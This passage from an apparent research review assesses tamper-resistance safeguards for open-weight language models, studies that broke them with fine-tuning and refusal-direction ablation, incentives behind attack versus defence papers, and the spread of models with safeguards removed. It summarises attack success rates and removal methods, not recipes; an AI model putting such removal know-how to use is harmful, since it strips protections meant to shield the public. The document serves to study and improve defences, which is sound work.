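SEAM made almost no difference on AdvBench and HarmBench. TAR held up better, but how much better is unclear because its two reported attack success rates on HarmBench, 33 and 77 per cent, don't match. In the repeated-tries analysis, five tries chosen at random succeeded on 52 per cent of the HarmBench requests, so the best of all 96 tries could not be 33 per cent if both sets of figures describe the same experiment. Kuo and colleagues do not explain the difference. If 77 per cent is right, TAR's advantage over SEAM on HarmBench shrinks from 60 percentage points to 16.

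TAR's low figure on the third collection is also uncertain. In a later experiment, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge model and a separate set of requests from that collection, and the same method succeeded against TAR 83 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent before. On a small Gemma model, the success rate against TAR was 76 per cent, slightly below the 80 per cent against SEAM.

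Some of TAR's resistance may also have come from damage to the model. Llama scored 47 per cent on a general knowledge test when protected with TAR, compared with 63 per cent with SEAM and 68 per cent without protection. A model that knows less probably gives fewer answers that a judge would mark as harmful.

The 96 tries were different settings of the same method, and Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of them worked. For SEAM on the third collection, a setting picked at random succeeded on 4 per cent of requests, while at least one of the 96 succeeded on 73 per cent. This way of counting explains much of the headline figure, but a single setting chosen beforehand on other requests still succeeded 58 per cent of the time. For TAR, a setting chosen the same way succeeded only 6 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for all 96.

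Carlini and colleagues' checklist supports counting the best attack on each example, because a defence has to withstand whichever attack works best. So 73 per cent is a fair estimate of the share of requests on which a persistent attacker can get past SEAM.

By the same authors' rule about staying within a defence's stated claims, Kuo and colleagues did not break TAR or SEAM, because the developers had promised resistance to fine-tuning and the attacks used other methods. Kuo and colleagues reply that anyone with the weights can use these methods and would probably try them before going to the trouble of training. This reply is convincing for someone deciding whether to release a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a conference paper that evaluates three other open-weight models, likewise argues that tamper resistance requires more than resistance to harmful training.

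Kuo and colleagues also trained their own versions of the safeguards. Their version of TAR simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of the original 64, and they trained SEAM on different data than its developers used. Either change could have weakened the safeguards. The TAR result is not very surprising in any case, because Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported only a modest benefit from using TAR to protect refusals.

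The paper ends with a new defence, which trains a model against the stronger of the two attacks. It reduced that attack's success rate on the small Gemma model from 93 to 49 per cent, though the model then refused 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none. On the 8-billion-weight Llama, the attack's success rate fell from 99 to 65 per cent, while that of fine-tuning stayed at about 77 per cent. Researchers who propose a new defence have some interest in showing that existing ones fail, so the unexplained figures need closer scrutiny. These researchers also tested their defence mainly against the kind of attack used to train it, which Carlini and colleagues warn is likely to exaggerate robustness.

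The high rates for unprotected models were already known, but Kuo and colleagues also found that SEAM's elaborate training against one route left another almost as open as before. They take this as evidence that safeguards need to eliminate harmful knowledge.

### Longer training

Zloczower and colleagues assumed that each defence worked as its developers said against the attack those developers had tested, then asked what happened if the attack ran longer. They changed only the attack's length, to rule out the objection that they had used an unusually clever attack. Carlini and colleagues had recommended checking longer attacks in 2019.

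They put six defences, including Vaccine, CTRAP and SDD, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They then trained every protected model on the same 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the set at each of three training speeds, which gave 72 runs. For comparison, they attacked the unprotected models in the same way.

At 21 points in each run, the researchers gave the model 1,000 harmful requests that it had not trained on. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they would be to someone with a harmful aim. The researchers also measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

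All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372, but individual rises ranged from 0.022, which would satisfy a defender, to 0.520. The comparison with unprotected models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest training speed, the six protected models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527 and the unprotected one finished at 0.528, so the six protective training methods made practically no difference by the end.

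Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defences delay an attack rather than prevent it. Even this may overstate the protection, since they also report that harmfulness in most protected runs rose during the first pass through the examples, as it did in the unprotected models.

Other runs ended differently, as these four at the highest training speed show.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | General ability (0 to 1) |
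|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The clear exception is VAA on Zephyr. VAA disturbs the weights during safety training and puts more emphasis on the examples the model handles worst. It kept harmfulness below 0.07 at all three training speeds, but it made the model much less capable from the start, with a score of 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the unprotected Zephyr. Nobody knows whether the protection would survive more than three passes through the examples.

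VAA is designed to keep harmful training from working, and CTRAP is designed to make such training ruin the model. On Qwen3, the model protected by VAA became more harmful, but its ability fell to about the level of guessing, which could still frustrate an attacker. On Zephyr, the attack on CTRAP produced a harmful model that had lost only a modest part of its ability. In these two runs, each defence therefore behaved more like the other kind. An attack on an unprotected model could not have shown this. The results suggest that developers should measure how their safeguards behave under attack rather than assume they work as designed.

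Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge most of their experiment's limits. They ran each combination once, although Qi and colleagues had shown how much results can vary between runs. All the harmful examples came from one dataset, and the longer attacks repeated the same examples. They used the same ability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences and to report the results. The six defences they tested do not include TAR, SEAM or RepNoise.

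Running each combination only once probably matters less here than in a test where a defence succeeds. A lucky run for the attacker could explain one failure, but is unlikely to explain the same pattern across four models, six defences and three speeds. The lack of repeat runs matters more for VAA on Zephyr, the one result that favours a defence, because another run might have gone differently.

### Whose version of the defence?

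Testers can make a defence look weak by building it badly, and the tests of TAR show how much this matters. Qi and colleagues attacked the released models and recovered the knowledge they were meant to lack. Kuo and colleagues trained their own version of TAR to protect refusals and found it more resistant than SEAM in most of their comparisons. The PATCHER team adapted TAR to a much smaller model and found it worse than ordinary safety training. The models and purposes differed, so these results don't contradict one another, but they aren't enough to rank TAR against other defences.

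Zloczower and colleagues also had to build their protected models, using the developers' code where they could. They tuned four of the defences to be safe and capable before attacking them, which is fairer than using default settings. They adapted one method, originally designed to make models forget hazardous biology, to protect refusals instead, so its failure is weaker evidence about how well the original works.

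Rebuilding a defence is also slow. Carlini and colleagues mention that one team spent five times as long reconstructing a set of published image defences as attacking them. Releasing the exact protected model lets testers skip this work and leaves little room for dispute. This is why the study by Qi and colleagues is the most convincing of the three, even though it covers only two defences.

None of the three studies tested a model trained on filtered data, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*. The results therefore apply to safeguards that developers add after a model has learned the dangerous material.

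## Do publication incentives draw effort away from work on safeguards?

In 2026, Zloczower and colleagues tested six safeguards by running an ordinary attack for longer, a check that Carlini and colleagues had recommended in 2019. Two of those safeguards, Vaccine and Booster, had been public since 2024. Meanwhile, other researchers kept publishing new ways to remove refusals that were already easy to remove. Those new attacks may have drawn effort away from such tests, but this timing is not enough to establish that.

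### What crowding out would mean

Attack papers crowd out work on safeguards only if some researchers who publish attack variants would have built or tested safeguards if variants had been less rewarding. In ICLR Blogposts, Rando advises researchers to prefer problems where their effort makes more difference, which assumes that they can shift their effort in this way.

The number of attack papers doesn't show how much work on safeguards was lost. Suppose researchers publish 20 papers on attack variants in a year. If such papers brought them no professional benefit, they might instead have written 12 papers on unrelated topics and five on safeguards, and published nothing in place of the other three. If the variants also led other people to write four defence papers that would not otherwise exist, the field has lost one paper on safeguards. Nobody knows the real figures.

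Papers that remove safeguards could crowd out work on safeguards by taking up researchers' time, reviewers' attention, or citations and prestige. The effect on time is the most direct, since someone who spends six months on another variant of a removal method can't spend those months testing a safeguard. If this effect is strong, we would expect defence work to grow more slowly where variants multiply, and the people producing variants to be ones who could have done defence work instead.

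Conferences depend on volunteer reviewers, and mostly the same people are qualified to judge tampering attacks and safeguards against them. If papers on attack variants overload these reviewers, they will read everything in the area less carefully. Published defences would then be badly tested, though there would not necessarily be fewer of them.

Citations and prestige influence research more slowly, by shaping which skills newcomers choose to develop. If these incentives favour attacks, a careful attack paper should be easier to publish, attract more citations and help more in getting a job than an equally careful defence paper.

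At least some researchers can do both kinds of work. Xiangyu Qi led the 2023 paper on harmful fine-tuning, a June 2024 paper on a defence, and the 2025 test of TAR and RepNoise. His case makes it plausible that researchers could switch from variants to safeguards, although his attack work seems to have led to his defence work rather than replaced it.

### The price of a variant and the price of a defence

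Testing a new variant of an attack takes one small model, a public set of harmful requests and a published success rate to beat. Comparing four methods on three models with 200 requests produces 2,400 answers to score. The attack itself may cost very little; Lermen and colleagues, for example, removed the safeguards of a 70-billion-weight model for under $200. Rebuilding earlier methods for comparison used to be the tedious part, but Fang and colleagues have had AI agents do it for 30 jailbreaks.

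Testing one safeguard on one model the way Zloczower and colleagues did would take a developer far more work. The developer would train both the protected model and an unprotected copy at three speeds, which makes six runs of 3,375 steps each. The model would answer 1,000 requests at 21 points in each run, for a total of 126,000 answers. Repeating everything five times, as Qi and colleagues repeated their attacks, would bring the total to 630,000. Even then, the test would cover only one harmful dataset and an attacker who doesn't adapt to the safeguard.

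A university department could probably afford this. The harder problem is showing that a defence works, as Zhang (2026) explains in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. An attack claim is true if the attack works once, whereas a defence claim covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. Zhang gives the example of attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates people send to a shared model. These attacks are strongest when each update comes from a single training example, and a paper can report success under that condition. A defence has to work under realistic conditions without making the model much worse.

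Zhang adds that every new product gives attackers something new to break, so they can easily find novel results, while the next paper may break a defence. A defence can also interfere with other protections, such as by making a model more robust but less private. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so published research contains more attacks than defences even where protection exists. This last reason is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer may hide how it trained a safeguard but anyone can download the model and test it.

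For these reasons, a sound defence paper takes more work than an attack variant, but unsound defences have been published too. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that other researchers have bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Zhang's claim that the field holds defences to a stricter standard is therefore only half right, because the standard is stricter in principle but for years top conferences accepted defences that did not meet it.

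Researchers who develop a defence can either test it hard, with a fair chance of having nothing to publish, or test it the way everyone else does. That choice may affect the quality of safeguards more than the number of attack papers does.

### Counting the papers

Zhang has made the most direct attempt to compare the numbers of attack and defence papers. Zhang collected the works cited in 16 review articles on AI security, mostly from leading security conferences, and labelled each work as attack, defence or other based on its title, the review's description of it and, if necessary, its abstract. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defence paper.

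That ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. With duplicates left in, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40. One review, of attacks on models whose internals the attacker can't see, contributes 172 attacks and five defences, and without it the ratio drops to 1.10. Another, on mathematical guarantees of robustness, contributes 19 attacks and 162 defences. If only that review is left out, the ratio rises to 1.92. Zhang also counts tools that protect people from facial recognition as attacks, because they work by defeating a recognition system.

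For a further group of surveys, Zhang reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. A survey with five attacks per defence has a ratio of 5 and one with five defences per attack has a ratio of 0.2, so they average 2.6 even though the two imbalances are equal and opposite. The average also leaves out a survey that cites 14 attacks and 68 defences. Across all the surveys with both figures, the totals are 641 attacks and 442 defences, or 1.45 to 1. One 2026 survey of jailbreaking lists 25 attacks and 31 defences, while another lists 41 attacks and eight defences. They cover nearly the same subject, so the difference must come largely from the choice of papers to cite, a limit that Zhang acknowledges.

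Security venues published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, while AI venues published 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers. Computer-vision conferences leaned strongly towards attacks, but NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, four of the main general AI conferences, each published more defence papers than attack papers. Papers on open-weight safeguards mostly go to general AI conferences, so if prestige pulls researchers in this area towards attacks, the mix of papers at those conferences doesn't show it. Acceptance rates and citations would be better evidence, but the counts described here don't include them.

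Zhang's categories also miss the work that is most in doubt. Benchmarks and datasets fall under "other", which the analysis leaves out. A paper that evaluates a way of exploiting a weakness counts as an attack, so Qi and colleagues' test of TAR would probably count as one, although it did more for safeguards than many defence papers.

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a large survey focused on fine-tuning, lists 23 attacks and 38 defences with dates. The search for papers started from a few early ones and followed citations forwards and backwards. The main search is recorded as complete in September 2024, though later papers have been added. The table below groups these entries by year of first appearance, with one attack moved from 2024 to 2025 because its printed date looks like a mistake. The last column gives the fifteen defences that Zloczower and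 colleagues reviewed, by year of formal publication.

| Year | Attacks in the survey | Defences in the survey | Of these, applied before release | Defences reviewed by Zloczower and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| 2025 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 2026 (part) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 38 | 12 | 15 |

The number of defences in the survey falls from 28 in 2024 to 6 in 2025, while the number of attacks rises. At least part of the fall, which looks like crowding out, is due to the survey's search date. Eight of the fifteen defences in the last column are missing from the survey's table, and seven of those eight were published in 2025 or later.

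The totals also change if only work relevant to open-weight models is counted. Only 12 of the 38 defences act before a model's release. The other 26 need a company that controls later training or repairs the model afterwards, so they can't constrain someone who has downloaded it. At least eight of the 23 attacks disguise harmful data or use harmless data, which the survey presents as ways to get past the filters of hosted services. Someone who has the weights doesn't need these methods. Adding the eight missing defences to the 12 gives 20 pre-release defences, compared with at most 15 attacks that matter for open weights. Neither list is complete, and the attack list leaves out refusal-direction ablation.

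A neighbouring field, the security of robots and other physical systems that AI models control, has a similar balance of attack and defence work. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists 58 attacks and 61 defences up to mid-August 2026, including 21 attacks and 27 defences from 2025 and 30 attacks and 23 defences from 2026. Attack and defence work grew together in this field, but we can't tell from these counts whether defence work would have grown faster without the attack work.

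*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 per cent of AI safety papers in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025, while research on understanding models fell from 56 to 33 per cent. These figures don't separate attacks from defences, and the number of papers on understanding models may have grown even as their share fell. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for recurring mistakes in 72 papers on language models and security, chosen from more than 1,000 candidates, but sorted them by topic.

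Repetition among attacks is better documented. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers published between early 2023 and mid-2026, then sorted them into 507 categories. People checked 200 of the classifications and agreed with 92 per cent. In late 2023, about 27 per cent of newly reported attacks added a new category, and the rate then settled at around 18 per cent. GCG, the automated attack that researchers still use as a standard, appears under 29 names. This supports Rando's impression that most jailbreak papers look alike, but the rate depends on how finely one draws the categories, and the analysis excludes attacks that need access to the weights.

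They also found that attacks meant to get past a model's safety training account for 377 of the 507 categories. Standard benchmarks exist for these attacks, but none of the six they examined covers attacks that disrupt a service. Benchmarks probably attract papers, and many papers on a topic probably lead people to build benchmarks.

There appears to be no reliable published count of attack, defence and evaluation papers on open-weight models. A reliable count would require a systematic search, a separate category for tests of existing safeguards and, ideally, the papers that conferences rejected.

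### More submissions, thinner reviewing

Machine-learning conferences have grown greatly, whatever the balance between papers on attacks and papers on defences. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 9,653 in 2024, according to *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (2026). *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, after finding that reviewers had broken a no-AI rule they had agreed to. These figures imply roughly 25,000 submissions that year.

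*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that ICLR looks set to receive more than 60,000 submissions for 2027, and cites the journal *Science* in linking the surge to AI. ICLR lacks qualified reviewers, so it will cap submissions at 20 per author and restrict authors who have never published at a major venue. About a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author to review other papers in return. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Pangram Labs, a maker of AI-text detectors, that flagged 21 per cent of ICLR 2026's 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the figure is approximate.

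None of these sources covers AI safety, or papers on removing safeguards, separately. Attack variants can't explain much of the general strain on peer review, since even 500 of them would be less than 1 per cent of 60,000 submissions. The strain still affects this field, because a reviewer can check in a minute that 90 per cent is more than 82, but needs a good part of a day to work out whether a defence's developers tested it fairly against attacks. Overload therefore helps papers with a clear numerical result, including defence papers with weak evaluations.

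The same pressure may hurt slow work. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) observes that a rejected paper is often no longer novel enough to be accepted by the time its authors resubmit it. A study that follows safeguards over many months is more exposed to this risk than one that takes a few weeks.

AI tools also make testing less work. Zloczower and colleagues disclose that they used language models to help write their paper, check its descriptions against cited works and draft part of its argument. Agents that can rebuild 30 jailbreaks could presumably rebuild published defences as well. Whether researchers use these tools to test more or just to produce more variants depends on what conferences reward.

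### Novelty on both sides

The best evidence against simple crowding out is that researchers publish defences at good venues. Twelve of the fifteen defences in Zloczower and colleagues' review were published in 2025 or later. Four of those appeared at ICLR, two at ICML, two at the language-processing conference ACL, and the rest at other peer-reviewed venues.

The recent growth in defences was a little less steep than the dates suggest, because TAR, Booster and T-Vaccine count as 2025 papers but were all public in 2024. The review also lists only defences that passed peer review, so it doesn't show how many were rejected. Still, the field would not look like this if attacks had displaced defences.

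A better explanation may be that reviewers reward novelty whether a paper attacks or defends, leaving too little effort for repeating experiments, running them for longer and checking other people's claims. That would lead to many named defences and few tests of them, which is roughly the situation. Together, Qi and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues, and Zloczower and colleagues tested nine of the fifteen defences. They reran the developers' own attacks several times only for TAR and RepNoise. They did not test the other six (T-Vaccine, Antibody, LoX, AntiDote, KT-IPA and MLAC), although papers on newer defences sometimes include older ones in their comparisons.

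Many developers' own tests are narrow too. The fine-tuning survey classifies the attacks used in 30 defence papers, and 28 used only the basic kind, meaning ordinary training on harmful data, harmless data or a mixture. That is partly reasonable, since many of the more elaborate attacks are designed to get past filters and some came out after the defences did. Testing with only basic attacks can still be careful, as the many tests of TAR show.

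Good tests can reach the best venues. ICLR 2025 published both TAR and Qi and colleagues' paper showing how unevenly TAR held up. But that paper and Tramèr and Carlini's 2020 study of image defences both overturned claims. A test that confirmed a defence would be equally informative but much harder to publish. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites an estimate that more than 85 per cent of published results are positive, which puts reports of failed methods at a disadvantage. Confirmations are at a disadvantage for a different reason, because their results are positive but not new.

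VAA on the Zephyr model was the only combination of defence and model that withstood Zloczower and colleagues' attack. Somebody should repeat those runs, double their length and try other harmful data. But few doctoral students would choose this project, because the result would be either one more broken defence or a finding that an existing method works on one small model.

The two explanations differ on what would happen if researchers were no longer rewarded for publishing attack variants. If attack papers simply crowd out work on safeguards, some of the freed effort would go into tests like that one. If the problem is that publication rewards novelty, much of it would go into proposing another named defence.

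### Chasing the number

Schwinn and colleagues argue that work on robustness made little progress for a decade largely because researchers concentrated on better benchmark figures and neglected rigorous evaluation. This produced defences that only seemed to work, and other researchers then spent their time exposing them. Schwinn and colleagues expect language-model research to repeat the pattern with more at stake, because its definitions of harm are vaguer, its evaluations are hard to reproduce, and researchers often compete for the highest attack success rate against companies' closed models.

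Schwinn and colleagues' complaint applies to both attacks and defences, so it supports the novelty explanation more than the crowding-out one. It only partly fits tampering research, because they write mainly about manipulated inputs and want more work on small open models, which tampering researchers already use. Their concerns about judges, software details and untuned settings apply directly.

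They also predicted that outsiders would correct weak defences less often than they had for image classifiers, because many researchers would lack the resources or the incentive. This has proved partly wrong. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences later in 2025, and Kuo and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues followed in 2026. They based the prediction on how slow and unreliable prompt attacks are, but fine-tuning is a cheap and dependable way to attack most open models. A lack of incentive is therefore a more likely explanation than a lack of resources for the shortage of tampering tests on small models.

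The metrics may not explain the slow decade. Rando and colleagues point out that robustness to small changes in an image, an exactly defined problem, remains unsolved after about ten years of work. Image researchers eventually had shared leaderboards and standard attacks. Better habits would have kept them from believing in broken defences, but the problem might have stayed unsolved anyway. Better habits might also not be enough to produce safeguards that withstand determined fine-tuning.

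Schwinn and colleagues raise some objections themselves. Simplified problems can drift away from real threats, and they cite image defences that resisted tiny pixel changes but failed against simple colour changes. People found that many models comply with a harmful request when it is reworded in the past tense, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed. Models may also change so quickly that careful work on a narrow problem is out of date by the time it is published. These are fair reasons to keep some exploratory attack research, but not to keep testing the same small models with the same requests.

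### Do attacks create the demand for defences?

If attack papers prompt people to build safeguards, discouraging such papers could reduce defence work. The history of harmful fine-tuning offers some evidence that they do. The survey lists five attacks from October and November 2023. OpenAI, Google and other providers then added filters for customers' training data, and in February 2024 alone, researchers released five of the defences that the survey describes as the early batch, starting with Vaccine. That burst of work seems very unlikely without the attacks.

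However, those five defences needed only the founding attacks. The many later variants deserve less credit, and 28 of the 30 defence papers that the survey classified did not use the elaborate variants. Variants did put pressure on the providers' filters, which matters for hosted models. For downloaded models, the attacks that changed defence research after 2023 were mostly tests of a particular safeguard, such as Qi and colleagues' test of TAR. These tests already count as worthwhile under Rando's criteria.

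Zhang considers a related view, that a young field needs more attacks because nobody can defend a system before learning how it fails. Zhang accepts this for new areas but not for well-studied ones, and notes that the surplus of attacks in the reviews grew between 2017 and 2022, when one would have expected it to shrink. The apparent narrowing since then may only be due to the time new papers take to appear in reviews. Fine-tuning against refusals is now well studied, but attacks on safeguards that rely on filtered training data are not, since hardly anyone outside *Deep Ignorance* has tried them.

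Zhang also reports the objection that the field needs usable defences more than it needs defence papers. This objection is hard to dismiss for open-weight models, because TAR and VAA both made models noticeably less capable before any attack began. Academic rewards have little influence on whether a company accepts that loss of capability.

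## Does publishing another removal method help people who want to misuse models?

Another removal paper could waste research effort, and it could also help someone who wants to misuse a model. Researchers have to weigh the risk of misuse against whatever the paper teaches the people who build safeguards.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to compare the two effects. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full weights OpenAI held back in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving its maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

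### Who gains from a published method

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would have had the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another, and whether they could use it. Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what a paper contains. A scientific insight mainly helps strong researchers who hadn't thought of it, while code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained weights help people who couldn't afford the training.

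The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters whether more people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and whether anyone can get it to where it is needed. A paper gives defenders a valuable warning if it reveals one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, but if there is a single obvious route to misuse, they already know about it.

Disclosing software flaws does well on these tests, because makers can often write a complete repair within weeks and send it out automatically. Disclosing lock flaws does badly because they are harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer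 security. They deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, so a bad result under their framework is not by itself a reason to keep a paper private.

### A flaw without a patch

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be hard to defend against because it exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. The weakness of refusal training is hard to fix for a different reason. It lies in a digital file, which is normally the easiest thing to repair, but developers can't repair copies that people already hold. People who want to misuse a model also lack the usual reason to install a patch. Web browser users want flaws fixed because the flaws expose them to attack, whereas a repaired model would be less useful to someone running it without safeguards in order to misuse it.

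A fix for a published weakness reaches only later models, so its value depends on what earlier ones can already do. If an old model can write convincing scam messages, a safer successor doesn't remove that ability. But if no released model can yet give serious help with a biological weapon, demonstrating a weakness on a small model today may lead to a better safeguard before developers release a model that can. This is a good security reason to publish, but only while no released model has the dangerous ability and only if a better safeguard is possible.

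Some disclosures help people who already have the weights. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on harmless data weakens refusals, which gives companies a reason to retest any model they have customised, and they can do so immediately.

Bengio and colleagues also list several defences that don't depend on the model, including screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences and requiring more than a password to log in to an account. These would work against someone using an old model. Evidence that safeguards fail strengthens the case for these defences, but Bengio and colleagues found little research on how well they work against AI-related risks. Another removal method is also unlikely to persuade anyone the earlier ones didn't.

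### What a new paper adds for a misuser

On a model with ordinary refusal training, a new removal method gives misusers little extra help, because plain fine-tuning already works. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this as a complete excuse. They think researchers should ignore the arguments that another group will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds only slightly to what is already in print, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Otherwise every group that made removal cheaper between 2022 and 2024 could have defended publishing by pointing out that removal was already possible.

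Even taken together, papers on removing safeguards by fine-tuning have given fairly little help to people who want to misuse models. Fine-tuning is the normal way to customise a model, and people can weaken safeguards with it by accident, so outsiders would have discovered this without any papers. Refusal-direction ablation, by contrast, came from research into how models work internally. Shevlane and Dafoe note that very few people outside the research community may be capable of such insights, even if many can apply them afterwards.

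Arditi and colleagues expected their method to make safeguards only marginally easier to remove. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, May 2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered with this method, up from about 600 in 2024. They outnumbered the models whose safeguards people had removed by other means. The method clearly spread further than "marginally" suggests, but Arditi and colleagues may still have been right about the overall risk, since many of these people could have used fine-tuning instead.

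Cheaper removal methods matter where cost still stops people. For a model with 8 billion weights, cutting the computing time from minutes to seconds changes nothing. Most individuals still can't afford to work with the largest open models, so a much cheaper method for those could increase the number of possible attackers. Methods that do less damage to a model, such as Wollschläger and colleagues', mainly help someone who needs it to do difficult work, like writing complicated malicious code, because a damaged model can still write threats or abuse.

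Publishing a way to defeat a claimed defence usually gives attackers very little at present. Researchers have applied TAR and SEAM to versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models whose originals anyone can still download, so an attacker has no reason to start with the protected version. Developers who might have relied on the safeguard learn much more. Attackers would gain more if a company released a very capable model only in protected form. A paper explaining how to restore dangerous knowledge to that model could then remove the main barrier to misusing it, and the company could not repair copies people had already downloaded.

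### How far have altered models spread?

The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The security company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made just over half of the copies. One has since disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models. 10a Labs says copies of the account's files persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

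Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after somebody released a program that automates removal in November 2025. Previously, people had needed to understand how the network works inside. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework predicts this increase, since easy-to-use tools help the least skilled.

The program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, and the other originals, roughly 155 a month, were still well above the old average. People may have made some of those with the program too, because about a fifth of all the originals gave no sign of the method. The old average also covers 22 months, so it could hide growth that began before the program appeared.

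Other counts use different definitions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 "uncensored" models by tracing which models and datasets each one came from. All 84 models in a random sample they checked were uncensored. But they counted any model without safeguards, including base models that never had any. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is one of these base models, so its download count doesn't measure demand for safeguard removal.

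The Insider's Russian-language summary of a 2026 *Financial Times* investigation quotes the automated program's author as saying that people have made more than 3,500 models with it, and that these have been downloaded over 13 million times in total. 10a Labs' figures imply only about 800 original models by early March. The author's figure covers two more months and may include copies, but nobody appears to have checked it.

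A model's label also doesn't guarantee that it will answer every request. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, in which they complied with 74 per cent of unsafe requests.

### Use and harm

A download doesn't show what anybody did with a model. To look for use, 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without safeguards. It classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous. A language model classified the applications, and nobody checked its classifications against human judgement. The applications had about seven stars each on average (a star is a user's bookmark), so most probably have few users.

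The number of new applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. That growth began months before the automated removal program came out, and 10a Labs links it to the spread of software that makes models easy to download and run. If 10a Labs is right, a lack of altered models was not holding application developers back, and another removal method would have made little difference to them. But the data end only a few months after the program's release, too soon to see its full effect.

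Lin and colleagues found 52 web services that run on uncensored models, one of which reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. Many offered sexual role-play, some of it involving children, and others offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build their own alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. These findings are direct evidence of harmful use, but they do not show how much of that use depended on someone removing a model's safeguards.

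The evidence of violent or fraudulent use is mostly anecdotal. According to WXXI News, somebody in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State group claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended a removal tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Neither account shows that an attack or a fraud followed.

Some criminal services don't use open-weight models. In August 2026, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reported that a chatbot sold openly to criminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, which xAI hosts. Counting every "uncensored" chatbot as a result of releasing weights would therefore overstate the harm from tampering.

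The best-documented harm involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that people will alter downloadable models for serious crimes and share the results. It is weaker evidence about papers on language models, because adapting an image generator to produce particular content is different from removing a chat model's refusals.

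None of these sources traces a particular attack or injury to a language model with its safeguards removed. That is only weak reassurance, because a model running on a private computer leaves no record with its developer, and a scam message looks the same whichever model wrote it. Bengio and colleagues say that criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

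Even if investigators traced a crime to one of these models, they would still have to show that a particular paper made a difference. The clearest link between a paper and practice is refusal-direction ablation, which researchers described in 2024 and the automated program uses. Nobody has shown a similar link for most of the variants published since.

### What researchers hold back

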